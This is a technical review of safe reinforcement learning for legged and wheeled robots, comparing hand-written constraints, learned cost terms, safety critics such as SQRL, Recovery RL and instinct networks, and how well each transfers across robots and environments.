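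To compare constraints with rewards alone, the researchers started with a twelve-term reward function they had carefully tuned for Raibo. It included penalties for body contact, fast joint movement, sliding feet and unusual postures. They then used either this reward function or the constraints to train policies for Anymal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo and has differently shaped legs. They retuned nothing, though the formula still adjusted the torque coefficient for the robot's mass.

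With constraints, Anymal C followed commands about as well as Raibo, but with the twelve-term reward it followed them poorly and held its hips far from their normal position. The posture penalty that had prevented this on Raibo was too small on Anymal C. Several other terms also had very different sizes on the two robots, so the balance that suited Raibo did not carry over to Anymal C.

This result supports the claim about manual reward design and contradicts the claim about manual constraints, but it comes from one pair of robots and one reward function, and it measures tracking and posture, not falls. On Raibo, the twelve-term reward worked better, with an average tracking error of 0.36 compared with 0.50. Kim and colleagues traced the difference to the formula for the tracking reward. Switching to the other formula, with new weights, reduced their error to 0.37 on Raibo, but the same set-up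 gave 0.55 on Anymal C. They regard this as successful transfer, though the error was about 50% higher than on Raibo.

### A new policy for every robot

Kim and colleagues trained the policies for each robot from scratch, which took about 24 hours for the first policy and 8 for the one that imitates it. Their results show that a written specification can transfer when engineers retrain under it, but not that a trained policy would stay within the same limits on another robot. A policy trained under constraints can also violate them when the environment changes. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) offers more flexibility by letting engineers use different constraint settings in training and deployment.

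Training in simulation also makes the test easier, because the early policies can break any limit without breaking a robot. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, kept a limit while a real 60-kg quadruped learned to walk. The engineer sets the largest acceptable tilt, 0.2 radians or about 11°, and the algorithm shifts weight from speed to stability as the robot leans:

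$$\text{weight on speed} = 1 - \min\Big\{\sum_i\Big(\frac{R_i}{\tau_i}\Big)^2,\ 1\Big\}.$$

$R_i$ is a cautious estimate of the tilt in one direction and $\tau_i$ is its limit. Speed has a weight of 0.75 at half the permitted tilt, with no tilt in the other direction, and a weight of zero at the limit. In five trials of almost an hour each, the robot learned to walk at about 0.3 metres per second without falling or exceeding the limit. A frame with slack ropes was in place to catch it.

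In their simulations, a tuned fixed penalty also worked, with three violations in 25,000 steps, but the robot walked at half the speed. Barriers with fixed weights, which they say include Kim and colleagues' method, did much worse, with an estimated violation probability of 0.16 to 0.60 during learning. This matters less for Kim and colleagues, whose policies had to meet their limits only by the end of simulated training. A tilt limit of about the same size did not reliably keep a simulated one-legged hopper from falling, because a hopper topples more easily.

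### Constraints on gait and constraints on danger

Five of the eleven constraints mainly protect the robot: three on joints, one on contact, and one on body height and tilt. Most of the others describe a way of walking. A robot that trots out of rhythm or lifts its left feet higher than its right is not necessarily in danger. The success of these constraints is evidence that written specifications of movement transfer, and such specifications are broader than safety but also less demanding. None of the eleven deals with people nearby or with places the robot should not enter. *LOCU* (2026) shows how an engineer might add such a rule. It starts with constraints on balance, body height and footstep timing for a biped and a quadruped, then adds a constraint on contact with hazards in a navigation task.

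The list also omits motor overheating, a common reason that long walks end early. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that legged robots often shut down long before the battery is empty because a few joint motors overheat. A motor can stay within its torque limit at every step and still overheat, because heat builds up over much longer periods than the training algorithm accounts for. The torque term in Kim and colleagues' reward lowers total effort but does not stop one motor from doing most of the work.

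Ségas and colleagues wrote a reward for lowering the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. They fitted a model of heat flow to two runs of a single Go2 quadruped. The model's predictions for all twelve motors were within about 1 °C on average on other Go2 robots and with other gaits, loads and speeds. The model transferred between robots of the same design, but somebody first had to recognise that heat was a hazard.

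### Harder cases on humanoids

Huang and colleagues also tested whether constraints from work on quadrupeds, including Kim and colleagues' framework, would suit the humanoid BRUCE. They added constraints on self-collision, foot lift and foot speed on contact to BRUCE's existing limits on energy and asymmetry. Training runs with all five constraints ended much earlier, which usually means the robot fell. None of the three training methods they tried brought self-collision under its limit.

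The limits could probably have been met. Huang and colleagues had taken the three new ones from values that their successful two-constraint policy had already reached, so a policy close to meeting all five existed, but training failed to find it. They suggest that the costs differed too much in size and that the network could not easily predict self-collisions from joint angles. A humanoid standing on one foot also has a very small base of support, which leaves fewer safe movements.

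Kim and colleagues showed that Atlas, a two-legged robot, can satisfy eleven constraints, at least in simulation. BRUCE had an additional tight energy limit, about 40% below what a standard policy used. Huang and colleagues also describe the original barrier method, without the adaptive thresholds. Either difference might explain the failure, and nobody has tested the two systems on the same humanoid.

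*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) says that Kim and colleagues made policies easier to tune, but that such methods need a separate cost estimate for every constraint and become unstable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation by having a single network estimate all the costs, which took about a tenth as many parameters as separate networks. This does not address the concern about stability. The lunar paper instead uses a simpler method, *CaT*, which Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) developed on a real quadruped. In *CaT*, any violation has some chance of ending the policy's future rewards, so ordinary training algorithms can handle the constraint with few changes. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) also uses *CaT*, in place of penalties that are hard to tune.

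Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, adapted this method to the Unitree G1 humanoid. They limited joint speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which commands change, much more strictly for the arms than for the legs. An arm joint may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and a leg joint at up to 600. The chance of ending a run starts to rise at 70% of a limit, so the policy gets a training signal before it breaks the limit.

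The same set of limits was used for carpet, grass, gravel, and uphill and downhill slopes. Under the constrained policy, the robot's head, torso and wrist shook less on all five terrains than under a policy trained with smoothness penalties. On grass the wrist measurement was 0.42, compared with 0.63 under the penalty policy, but on gravel, with three runs per policy, the ranges overlapped. With an unfamiliar load of 1.2 kg in one hand, the robot completed every run under the constrained policy, while an operator had to step in to steady it under the penalty policy. Each policy stayed the same across all the terrains, so the comparison tests the policy as well as the limits.

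Well-tuned penalties were still competitive in simulation. The policy trained with them exceeded the arm acceleration limit on 0.15% of steps, compared with 0.10% for the constrained policy, and followed commands slightly better. The difference was clearer on the real robot, where the constrained policy's arm accelerations were less than half as large. Panchal and colleagues chose their limits by measuring how an existing policy moved the same robot, and they warn that a robot with different motors may need different limits.

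## Policies trained under a correct rule and tested in new environments

Kenton and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested in simulation whether a trained policy would keep to a correct rule in an unfamiliar place. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who retrained for every robot, they trained agents on a limited number of maps and then placed them on new maps with no further training. Only the starting states differed between maps. The rewards and physics were the same, so lava was as bad on the new maps as on the old ones. Agents that were perfect on the training maps still went into the lava on new ones.

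### Perfect in training, dangerous on a new map

In the first setting, the agent had to get around walls and lava to reach a goal on a small grid, uncovering the map as it moved. It learned with DQN, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 maps, the standard agent sometimes ended up in the lava on a new one.

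*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) treats simple grid environments as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real environment.

One likely cause is memorisation. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that repeatedly training on the same environments distorts the dynamics the agent learns from, which affects its policy. With only ten training maps, for example, an agent may be able to tell which map it is on, and therefore where the lava is, from the first wall it sees. This shortcut works in training but doesn't help on new maps.

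Kenton and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One was to train nine networks instead of one and average their estimates of each action's value. Suppose a step to the left leads into lava. Eight networks estimate its value at −1, the ninth wrongly estimates it at 2, and all nine estimate the value of a step to the right at 0.5. An agent using only the ninth network would go left, but the average for left is −0.67, so an agent using the average goes right.

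The other remedy was a blocker, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action will be catastrophic and blocks the action if that probability exceeds 50%. It is simple and similar to the safety critic that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed. Both remedies reduced catastrophes, even with few training maps, without lowering the share of maps that the agent solved. Kenton and colleagues plotted the catastrophe rates as curves but did not state the percentages.

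Their harder setting was CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels that contain lava. They trained groups of five agents on between 10 and 200 levels, and averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. They report no test of the blocker in CoinRun. OATML, their research group at Oxford, suggests in a post about the work that averaging fails because the agents time their jumps differently. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the character cannot change course in the air. If one agent would jump early and another late, averaging may make the character follow one plan for a few steps and then the other, and land in the lava although either plan alone would have been safe. This can't happen on the grid, where each move takes effect at once.

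The five agents were still useful for predicting accidents. Kenton and colleagues combined the average of the agents' value estimates with a measure of how much they disagreed to predict catastrophes on 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels, including the disagreement measure improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or with 200 training levels. The warnings were meant to let a person step in, but a warning one step ahead is too late if the character is already in the air.

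### Safety Gym and a cost limit of zero

A policy can also break a correct rule in the environment where it was trained. Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, used the following parts of it:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Task | drive to a goal; push a box to a goal |
| Danger | hazards, which are marked areas the robot can enter but should not; pillars, which are solid |
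| Robot | Point, which turns and drives; Car, with two driven wheels; Doggo, with four legs |

The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal, or for moving the box closer, and a bonus on arrival. Touching a pillar adds 1 per step to a separate cost, and entering a hazard adds more the deeper the robot goes. The robot detects obstacles with a simulated lidar, which measures how near they are in each direction.

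He and colleagues trained policies with two standard methods. PPO-Lagrangian uses the multiplier described earlier. CPO (constrained policy optimization) restricts each update to a small change predicted to keep the cost within the limit. With a cost limit of 0.5, both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both kept violating it, even after training had settled.

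These methods have trouble with a limit of zero for two reasons. First, their cost fluctuates around the limit instead of staying under it. When the limit is 0.5, runs below it can offset runs above it, but cost can't fall below zero, so when the limit is zero every fluctuation is a violation. Second, the cost is zero until the robot is already in the hazard, so it doesn't indicate when the robot is getting close.

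He and colleagues first tried to fix this by hand, setting the limit below zero, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −1.0, CPO stopped violating the rule but earned much less reward, because an unmeetable limit makes it ignore the task and work only on reducing the cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved about the same as before.

They then charged the robot for every step towards the nearest danger:

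$$c(s_t) = \max\big(d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t),\ 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to that danger. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with good reward. CPO reached zero quickly, but its reward suffered. The same cost function can therefore suit one training method and not another.

A version without the maximum, which gave the robot a negative cost for moving away, failed with both methods. He and his colleagues attribute the failure to the negative costs. Over a run, the intermediate distances cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total cost is the starting distance minus the final one. A robot could drive straight through a hazard and still have a total cost below zero if it finished farther from danger than it started.

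### A cost term found by search

He and colleagues then had a program look for a better cost function. It keeps the written cost $c$ and adds a second term $c_\theta$, computed by a tiny network with 41 adjustable numbers $\theta$. The input is eight lidar readings of the hazards or pillars. The search solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ J_c(\pi_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_{c + c_\theta}(\pi) \le 0.$$

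Each policy trains under the combined cost, but the program scores the added term only by how often the trained policy breaks the original rule.

The search starts with 50 random networks. The program trains one CPO policy and one PPO-Lagrangian policy with each network, for a total of 100 training runs per round. It keeps the five networks with the fewest violations and creates the next 50 by rescaling their parameters or adding random noise to them. Once more than five networks reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest reward. The search took 54 hours on a computer with two graphics cards, compared with about 4 hours to train under a single cost function.

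The winning term penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, so it works as a safety margin. The network's output is always above zero, so no policy can bring the combined cost down to the limit, and none did in training. As with the negative limit, training therefore keeps pushing the policy to lower its cost, but now mostly near the hazards.

He et al. ran the search only on the task of driving the Point robot to a goal among hazards. They then trained new policies in other settings with the selected term unchanged, using five random seeds each. Both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations when pillars replaced the hazards, when the task was pushing a box, and when both changed. They also reached zero with the Car robot. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, but CPO never learned the task, with or without the added term. Policies trained with the term generally earned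 less reward than those trained without it.

He and colleagues retrained every policy, so these results are about the transfer of the cost function. A learned term transferred across three robots, but all three detected danger through the same kind of lidar reading, and He and colleagues say that the term is tied to the features of Safety Gym. The term also depended on the written cost. Training with the learned term alone produced fewer violations than training with the written cost alone, but did not eliminate them.

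Tripling the hand-written margin also led to zero violations, though with much less reward than the learned term. He and colleagues object that tuning a margin takes effort and requires the exact size and distance of each hazard, whereas their term needs only lidar. Still, the comparison shows that an engineer could have fixed the violations by hand by accepting less reward.

### Preparing for physics the robot has not met

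A policy that obeyed the rule in training can break it when the physics changes, as with the can-collecting robot's ageing battery. Some researchers keep the written constraint and prepare the policy for unfamiliar physics. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) does this with two agents. The first, the guide, learns to move around safely in a simulator with no task, and gets a bonus for covering distance so that it doesn't stand still. The second, the student, then learns the real task in an environment with different physics. The student acts until it incurs a cost, then the guide takes over for the rest of the run. The student also gets extra reward for acting like the guide, with a weight that depends on how far it is over the cost limit.

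To prepare the guide, Zubia and colleagues interfere with its actions. In one version, the simulator carries out

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{guide} + \alpha\,a_{noise},$$

so with $\alpha = 0.29$ nearly a third of each action is random. A heavier robot responds less to the same throttle, and from the guide's side that resembles an action that went wrong. A second version replaces the noise with an adversary that learns to cause as much cost as possible. A third rewards the guide for varying its actions.

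They prove a guarantee under three assumptions:

- The two environments have the same actions.
- The guide's observations can leave out parts of the new environment, such as the position of the goal, but nothing that affects future cost.
- The possible versions of the new physics differ from one another by a bounded amount.

Then, for some distance $\delta$, a guide that stays within the cost limit under all physics within $\delta$ of the simulator's will also stay within it in the new environment, as long as the limit there is no stricter.

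Finding such a guide is still most of the difficulty. The distance $\delta$ depends on the new physics, which the engineer does not know in advance, and there is no general formula for converting $\delta$ into an amount of noise. If $\delta$ is large, the only safe policy may be to do nothing. The theorem also applies only to the guide, and a violation has already happened by the time the guide takes over from the student.

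For the tests, Zubia and colleagues used a successor to Safety Gym with the Point robot. They varied its mass and friction from half to one and a half times their original values, in 64 combinations. The table gives the cost of guides trained with random noise, in the worst combination and, in brackets, on average:

| Noise $\alpha$ | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25) |
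|---|---|---|---|
| none | 805 (317) | 863 (269) | 537 (89) |
| 0.12 | 874 (438) | 843 (179) | 90 (34) |
| 0.23 | 2.3 (0.2) | 91 (22) | 286 (127) |
| 0.29 | 3.2 (0.1) | 96 (18) | 859 (168) |

With a single hazard, training with the right amount of noise kept the guide within its limit under all 64 combinations. With five hazards, noise cut the worst cost by about 90% but left it far above the limit. In the most crowded layout, the guide trained with the highest noise level in the table did worse than the one trained with none.

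Each figure comes from a single guide, so chance may account for much of it, and Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the best noise level. In the tests of varied actions with one hazard, a guide with that reward set to zero had a worst cost of 147, while the table's guide without noise had a worst cost of 805.

A robust guide did not always lower a student's cost. The guide with $\alpha = 0.29$ and one hazard had almost no cost on its own. When it taught a student that chose its actions partly at random, the cost in the first round of training was 19% lower on average than for a student learning alone, but 195% higher in the worst combination. When the student chose its actions deterministically, the cost was at least 63% lower in every combination. Zubia and colleagues point out that a guide that takes more risks can be more useful to a student than an overcautious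 one. The guide takes over when the student is in a hazard, and a guide that has learned to avoid hazards may also have had little training in getting out of them.

One difficult test tracked students throughout training, with five hazards, a robot 50% heavier and half the friction. The student with a robust guide committed almost no violations from the start and earned more reward early on than the student with an ordinary guide. All of these tests were in simulation.

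### Learning the physics without breaking the limit

The robot can instead learn the new physics as it goes and act cautiously where it is unsure. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained a model in varied simulated environments to predict what an action will do, how uncertain that prediction is and which states are catastrophic. In a new environment, the agent used the model to plan, avoiding actions that could end in catastrophe. In simulated driving, balancing, running and object handling, the agent had fewer failures and higher rewards than agents using other adaptation methods.

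Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee that holds while the robot is still learning. Their algorithm begins with a rough model of the physics and draws $M$ complete versions of the physics, $f^1, \dots, f^M$, that are consistent with it. Before each run, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M,$$

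where $d$ is the written cost limit and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. After the run, it updates the model and adjusts any version that the new data contradict. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain, so that each run teaches the robot something. Training ends when no safe policy would teach it enough.

With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real physics. A policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. If $p$ is the chance that a single version is close enough, the algorithm needs enough versions that the chance of missing every time, $(1-p)^M$, is at most some small $\delta$. Vignola and colleagues use a lower bound for $p$:

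$$p \ge \exp\big(-n\,(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $B$ limits how much the real physics can differ from the rough model, and $\phi$ grows as the closeness requirement becomes stricter.

Under the bound, the algorithm needs many more versions when the environment changes more. Suppose the state has two quantities, $B$ is 1, and the bound on $p$ is 0.01. The algorithm then needs about 300 versions for a 5% chance of missing. If $B$ doubles to 2, it needs about 6,000. If the state had seven quantities, the same doubling would multiply the number of versions by tens of thousands.

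Under these conditions, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training run and under the final policy. Single runs can still exceed the limit because it applies to an average. The guarantee also requires normally distributed random disturbances, a known value for $B$, and at least one policy that is safe under all the physics that $B$ allows.

Vignola and colleagues tested a simplified version on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15, which permitted light contact. They first collected 25,000 steps of driving with a safe but mediocre policy, or about seven minutes of data at 60 steps a second. The algorithm then trained on the car for 75 runs, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

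The reward rose above that of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A comparison version applied the limit only to the average prediction of the five neural networks that modelled the physics, and had higher costs during training. Averaging had been enough to reduce catastrophes on the grid of Kenton and colleagues, but on the car, requiring all five predictions to meet the limit was safer. The car's networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee does not apply and the evidence of safety on the car is experimental.

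The same car had also supplied the starting data, so the experiment shows safe improvement on a familiar machine more than transfer to a new one. Vignola and colleagues say the starting model could come from a simulator instead, with $B$ covering the difference from reality. An engineer would then have to know, before the robot has driven at all, how large that difference can be.

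## A learned predictor of failure for a robot's next task

Vignola and colleagues let a car learn its own physics, but a person still wrote the cost that the car had to limit. Srinivasan and colleagues argued that hand-written safety does not generalise, so in their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a person only labels failures, such as a fall or a dropped object. A network called the safety critic learns which actions lead to failures. The robot first trains on a task where failures do little harm, then uses the critic to avoid failures while it learns a riskier task.

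### From a failure label to a prediction

The failure label $I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. A program can easily check whether a robot is lying on the ground. It is much harder to list every combination of joint angles, speeds and motor commands that will put it there a second later, and the critic learns to recognize these combinations from experience.

The critic's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the chance of a later failure if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. It should satisfy the Bellman equation

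$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{safe}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. A failure has the value 1 and ends the run. Any other state and action have the average value of the next step, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{safe}$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over recorded steps.

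For example, suppose that a walking robot stumbles on 60% of long strides. After a stumble it can push on, which ends in a fall half the time, or brace itself, which ends in a fall one time in ten. If it avoids the stumble or the fall, the run ends safely. Here are the first two updates with all estimates starting at zero and a discount of 0.7, the default in SQRL:

| Action | First update | Second update |
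|---|---|---|
| Push on after a stumble | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Brace after a stumble | 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Long stride, if the policy then pushes on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.147 |
| Long stride, if the policy then braces | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.029 |

The first update lets the critic estimate the danger one step before the fall, and the second extends this to two steps.

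The long stride has two possible values because its risk depends on what the robot does next. SQRL blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ (0.1 by default), so the robot cannot push on after a stumble. A critic that learned from a reckless policy would estimate the long stride's risk at 0.147 and block it too, even though the stride is fairly safe for a robot that always braces. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore defined the critic's estimate as the risk under the policy that the critic restricts.

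In practice they did this only in part. They used the restricted policy to collect the critic's training runs, but drew $a'$ from the unrestricted policy when computing the right-hand side of the equation. Early in training, the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most of the safe actions that would have earned reward.

The estimates are also discounted, so they are lower than the actual probabilities of failure. A long stride followed by pushing on ends in a fall 30% of the time, but its discounted estimate is 0.147. An action that makes a fall certain seven steps later scores $0.7^7$, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the action is allowed. The discount therefore limits how far ahead the robot looks, much like the 10-step limit that Thomas and colleagues chose by hand.

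### Blocking risky actions

The restricted policy $\bar\pi$ is the ordinary policy $\pi$ with the risky actions removed:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so the program cannot check them all. It draws a batch of candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold and picks among the rest, favouring those with the highest probability under the policy. If every candidate is above the threshold, the robot takes the least risky one. This was typically an action that steadied the robot and left it little chance to earn reward for the rest of the run. During the first phase of training, the program instead favours actions just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from them about where actions become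 unsafe.

In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the policy learns the new task by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_{target}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu\,\big(\epsilon - Q(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

leaving out a constant. The first term is the new task's reward, and the second rewards variety in the robot's actions. The third is a penalty on predicted risk, and its weight $\nu$ adjusts during training in the same way as the multiplier in a constrained Markov decision process. Blocking alone could leave the policy proposing the same forbidden actions again and again. The penalty teaches it to propose safer ones.

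### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under four assumptions, every policy the robot tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted chance of failure below $\epsilon$. They did not claim that these assumptions held in the experiments.

| Assumption | How a new environment can break it |
|---|---|
| The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action the robot has experienced | New physics changes the true chance of failure |
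| An action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$ | A new surface causes rare slips |
| The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur in fine-tuning | A new speed, layout or hazard produces unfamiliar states |
| Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state | On ice, a moving robot may have no such action |

The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions. If the estimates are exact and the robot never takes an action rated above $\epsilon$, its risk stays below $\epsilon$. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions, and the third is the hardest to satisfy after a change. Even a new task in the same room can violate it, because a robot that has to walk faster reaches joint speeds it never reached before. The network still outputs a number for such a state, with no sign that it is a guess. Srinivasan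 and colleagues left this problem to future work.

The fourth assumption rules out states where failure has not yet happened but is unavoidable, such as Thomas and colleagues' example of a car going too fast to stop. A robot that has begun to topple may be in such a state. The critic can help keep the robot out of it, but the discount lowers the critic's prediction for failures that are many steps away.

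### Three simulated tests

In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It could cross a narrow bridge between them, where random disturbances to its movements might push it into the lava, or take a longer path around both. All the methods Srinivasan and colleagues tested learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was also safe during learning, with the agent falling into the lava in about 1% of runs.

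They then made the disturbances stronger and varied the threshold. At 0.05 the agent went around the pits, and at 0.2 it took the bridge. Unlike the penalty in the lava crossing, a limit on risk does not have to change when the detour gets longer, because the critic's estimate does not include the task reward.

The second test used a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With SQRL it fell in about 5% of runs while learning the faster gait. An ordinary learner with the same pre-training but no critic fell about three times as often. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method also worked when the speed stayed the same and the friction under the feet rose by 25%, and again when they randomised the friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. These are fairly mild changes in physics, and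 a slippery floor would probably have been a harder test than extra grip.

In the third test, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, then had to rotate it by an additional eighth. A drop counted as a failure. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but the ordinary learner became better at the task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the difference to a critic that was too cautious for the larger rotation. On the Minitaur, however, the critic made learning faster and steadier, because each fall ended the run and left the ordinary learner with less practice.

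The comparison was reasonably fair, because four earlier methods for safe or risk-averse learning, including constrained policy optimization, went through the same two phases. But all the tests were in simulation, and one fall in 20 runs would still be a lot for an expensive robot.

In each test, a person wrote the failure label and chose the threshold and the discount. The label transferred without trouble because a fall counts as a failure at any speed. But Srinivasan and colleagues call the threshold and discount task- and environment-specific, and recommend tuning them during pre-training because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe. Values that suit the old environment may then be wrong for the new one, as with hand-picked penalties.

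Each test also kept the same robot throughout. The Minitaur's critic takes that robot's sensor readings and motor commands as input, so it cannot be used on the hand. Sharing a critic between robots would require a common way to describe their different bodies.

### A separate policy for getting out of danger

In SQRL, a single policy learns both to earn reward and to avoid risk, and the two aims can conflict. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the work between two policies and uses a safety critic that works like SQRL's. A task policy proposes an action purely to earn reward. If the critic rates the action's risk above the threshold, a recovery policy takes over and chooses actions that lower the estimated risk until the danger has passed.

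Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away instead. If the task policy learns from what the robot actually did, it gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabelled the data so that the task policy learned as if its own proposal had led to the retreat. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

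Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on examples of failure before the task began. For the navigation tasks, they started the robot in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper had to pull a red block out of a group without toppling any, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements when it was close. They used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

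They scored each method by its number of successes divided by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method, and the five earlier methods it beat included SQRL. The safety critics in these comparisons all had the same examples of failure. The score can hide differences in safety, because 9 successes without a violation and 99 successes with 9 violations both give 10. In the block task, however, the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

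That version used a learned model of the physics to plan its recoveries. A simpler recovery policy, trained directly on the critic's estimates, did much worse with the blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. They also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed. In such cases the warning could still be useful for calling a person.

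In the block task, learners that penalised risk were sensitive to the size of the hand-set penalty, while Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of hand-set thresholds, at least when the discount stayed fixed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran one test on real hardware, a da Vinci surgical robot with delicate, rather imprecise arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. In this test, the team compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and one that used a multiplier, but not with SQRL, and ran each method three times. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method.

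None of this tests transfer the way the Minitaur work did, because the examples of failure came from the same environment as the task. Recovery RL makes better use of a safety critic, but it doesn't show whether the critic would still predict failure correctly on a different robot or in a different room.

### Instincts that carry over to new tasks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, did move a learned safety component to new tasks. They added a second network, the instinct, which receives the robot's observations and the action that the policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the policy's action $a_P$ gets through:

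$$a = m\,a_P + (1-m)\,a_I.$$

If the policy proposes moving forward at 0.1, the instinct proposes moving back at 0.1 and $m$ is 0.2, the robot moves back at 0.06. SQRL can only choose among actions that the policy might have taken, but the instinct can replace them with something else. (Grbic and Risi describe SQRL's blocking as suited to robots with a fixed list of actions, although Srinivasan and colleagues used it for continuous movement by drawing candidates.)

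Training had two stages. First, a policy learned to drive to a goal in Safety Gym with no hazards present. Then Grbic and Risi froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct to keep it out of them. The instinct's reward at each step was

$$r_I = (1 - hH)\,m\,r_t\,D,$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and $r_t$ is the progress towards the goal. A search over settings led to $H = 100$ and $D = 15$. With $m = 1$, progress of 0.01 earns 0.15 points on safe ground and loses 14.85 in a hazard. The factor $m$ discourages the instinct from interfering when there is no danger.

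This formula has the kind of flaw that reward audits are meant to find. Inside a hazard, moving 0.01 away from the goal earns 14.85 points, because the product of two negative factors is positive. The trained instinct avoided hazards anyway, but a small change in the set-up might have rewarded it for staying in them.

For the transfer test, a new policy with random starting weights learned one of two other tasks while protected by the instinct. One task was to press the correct button out of four, among eight randomly placed hazards. The other was to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a goal. On the button task, the robot had a median of 608 collisions across ten repetitions of training. Each repetition had about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot collided about once every hundred episodes.

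A policy that had practised on the first task with hazards but had no instinct collided far more often on both new tasks, and a policy that started from scratch collided even more. On the button task, the robot with the instinct moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward. On the box task, its typical reward was similar to the others'. Grbic and Risi did not compare the instinct with SQRL or a constrained method.

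Here a learned component reduced failures in new layouts and new tasks without retraining, but hazards produced the same sensor readings in every task, which made transfer easier. This condition plays the same role as SQRL's assumption about the pre-training data. Grbic and Risi also set the sensor ranges by hand, short for hazards and long for goals and boxes, so that many hazards at once would not overwhelm the robot's readings.

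The learners without an instinct relied on a hand-set collision penalty, and its best size varied between tasks even though the robot and the kind of hazard were the same. A penalty of 1 for each step in a hazard worked best in the button task, while a penalty of 10 worked best in the box task.

### The failures that learning requires

A robot can learn from failures only if some occur, which seems to defeat the purpose of preventing them. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this objection and compare the robot to a child who learns to walk by falling over in safe places. They suggest collecting failures in simulation, with a person present, or while the robot moves slowly, or using existing records such as data on car accidents.

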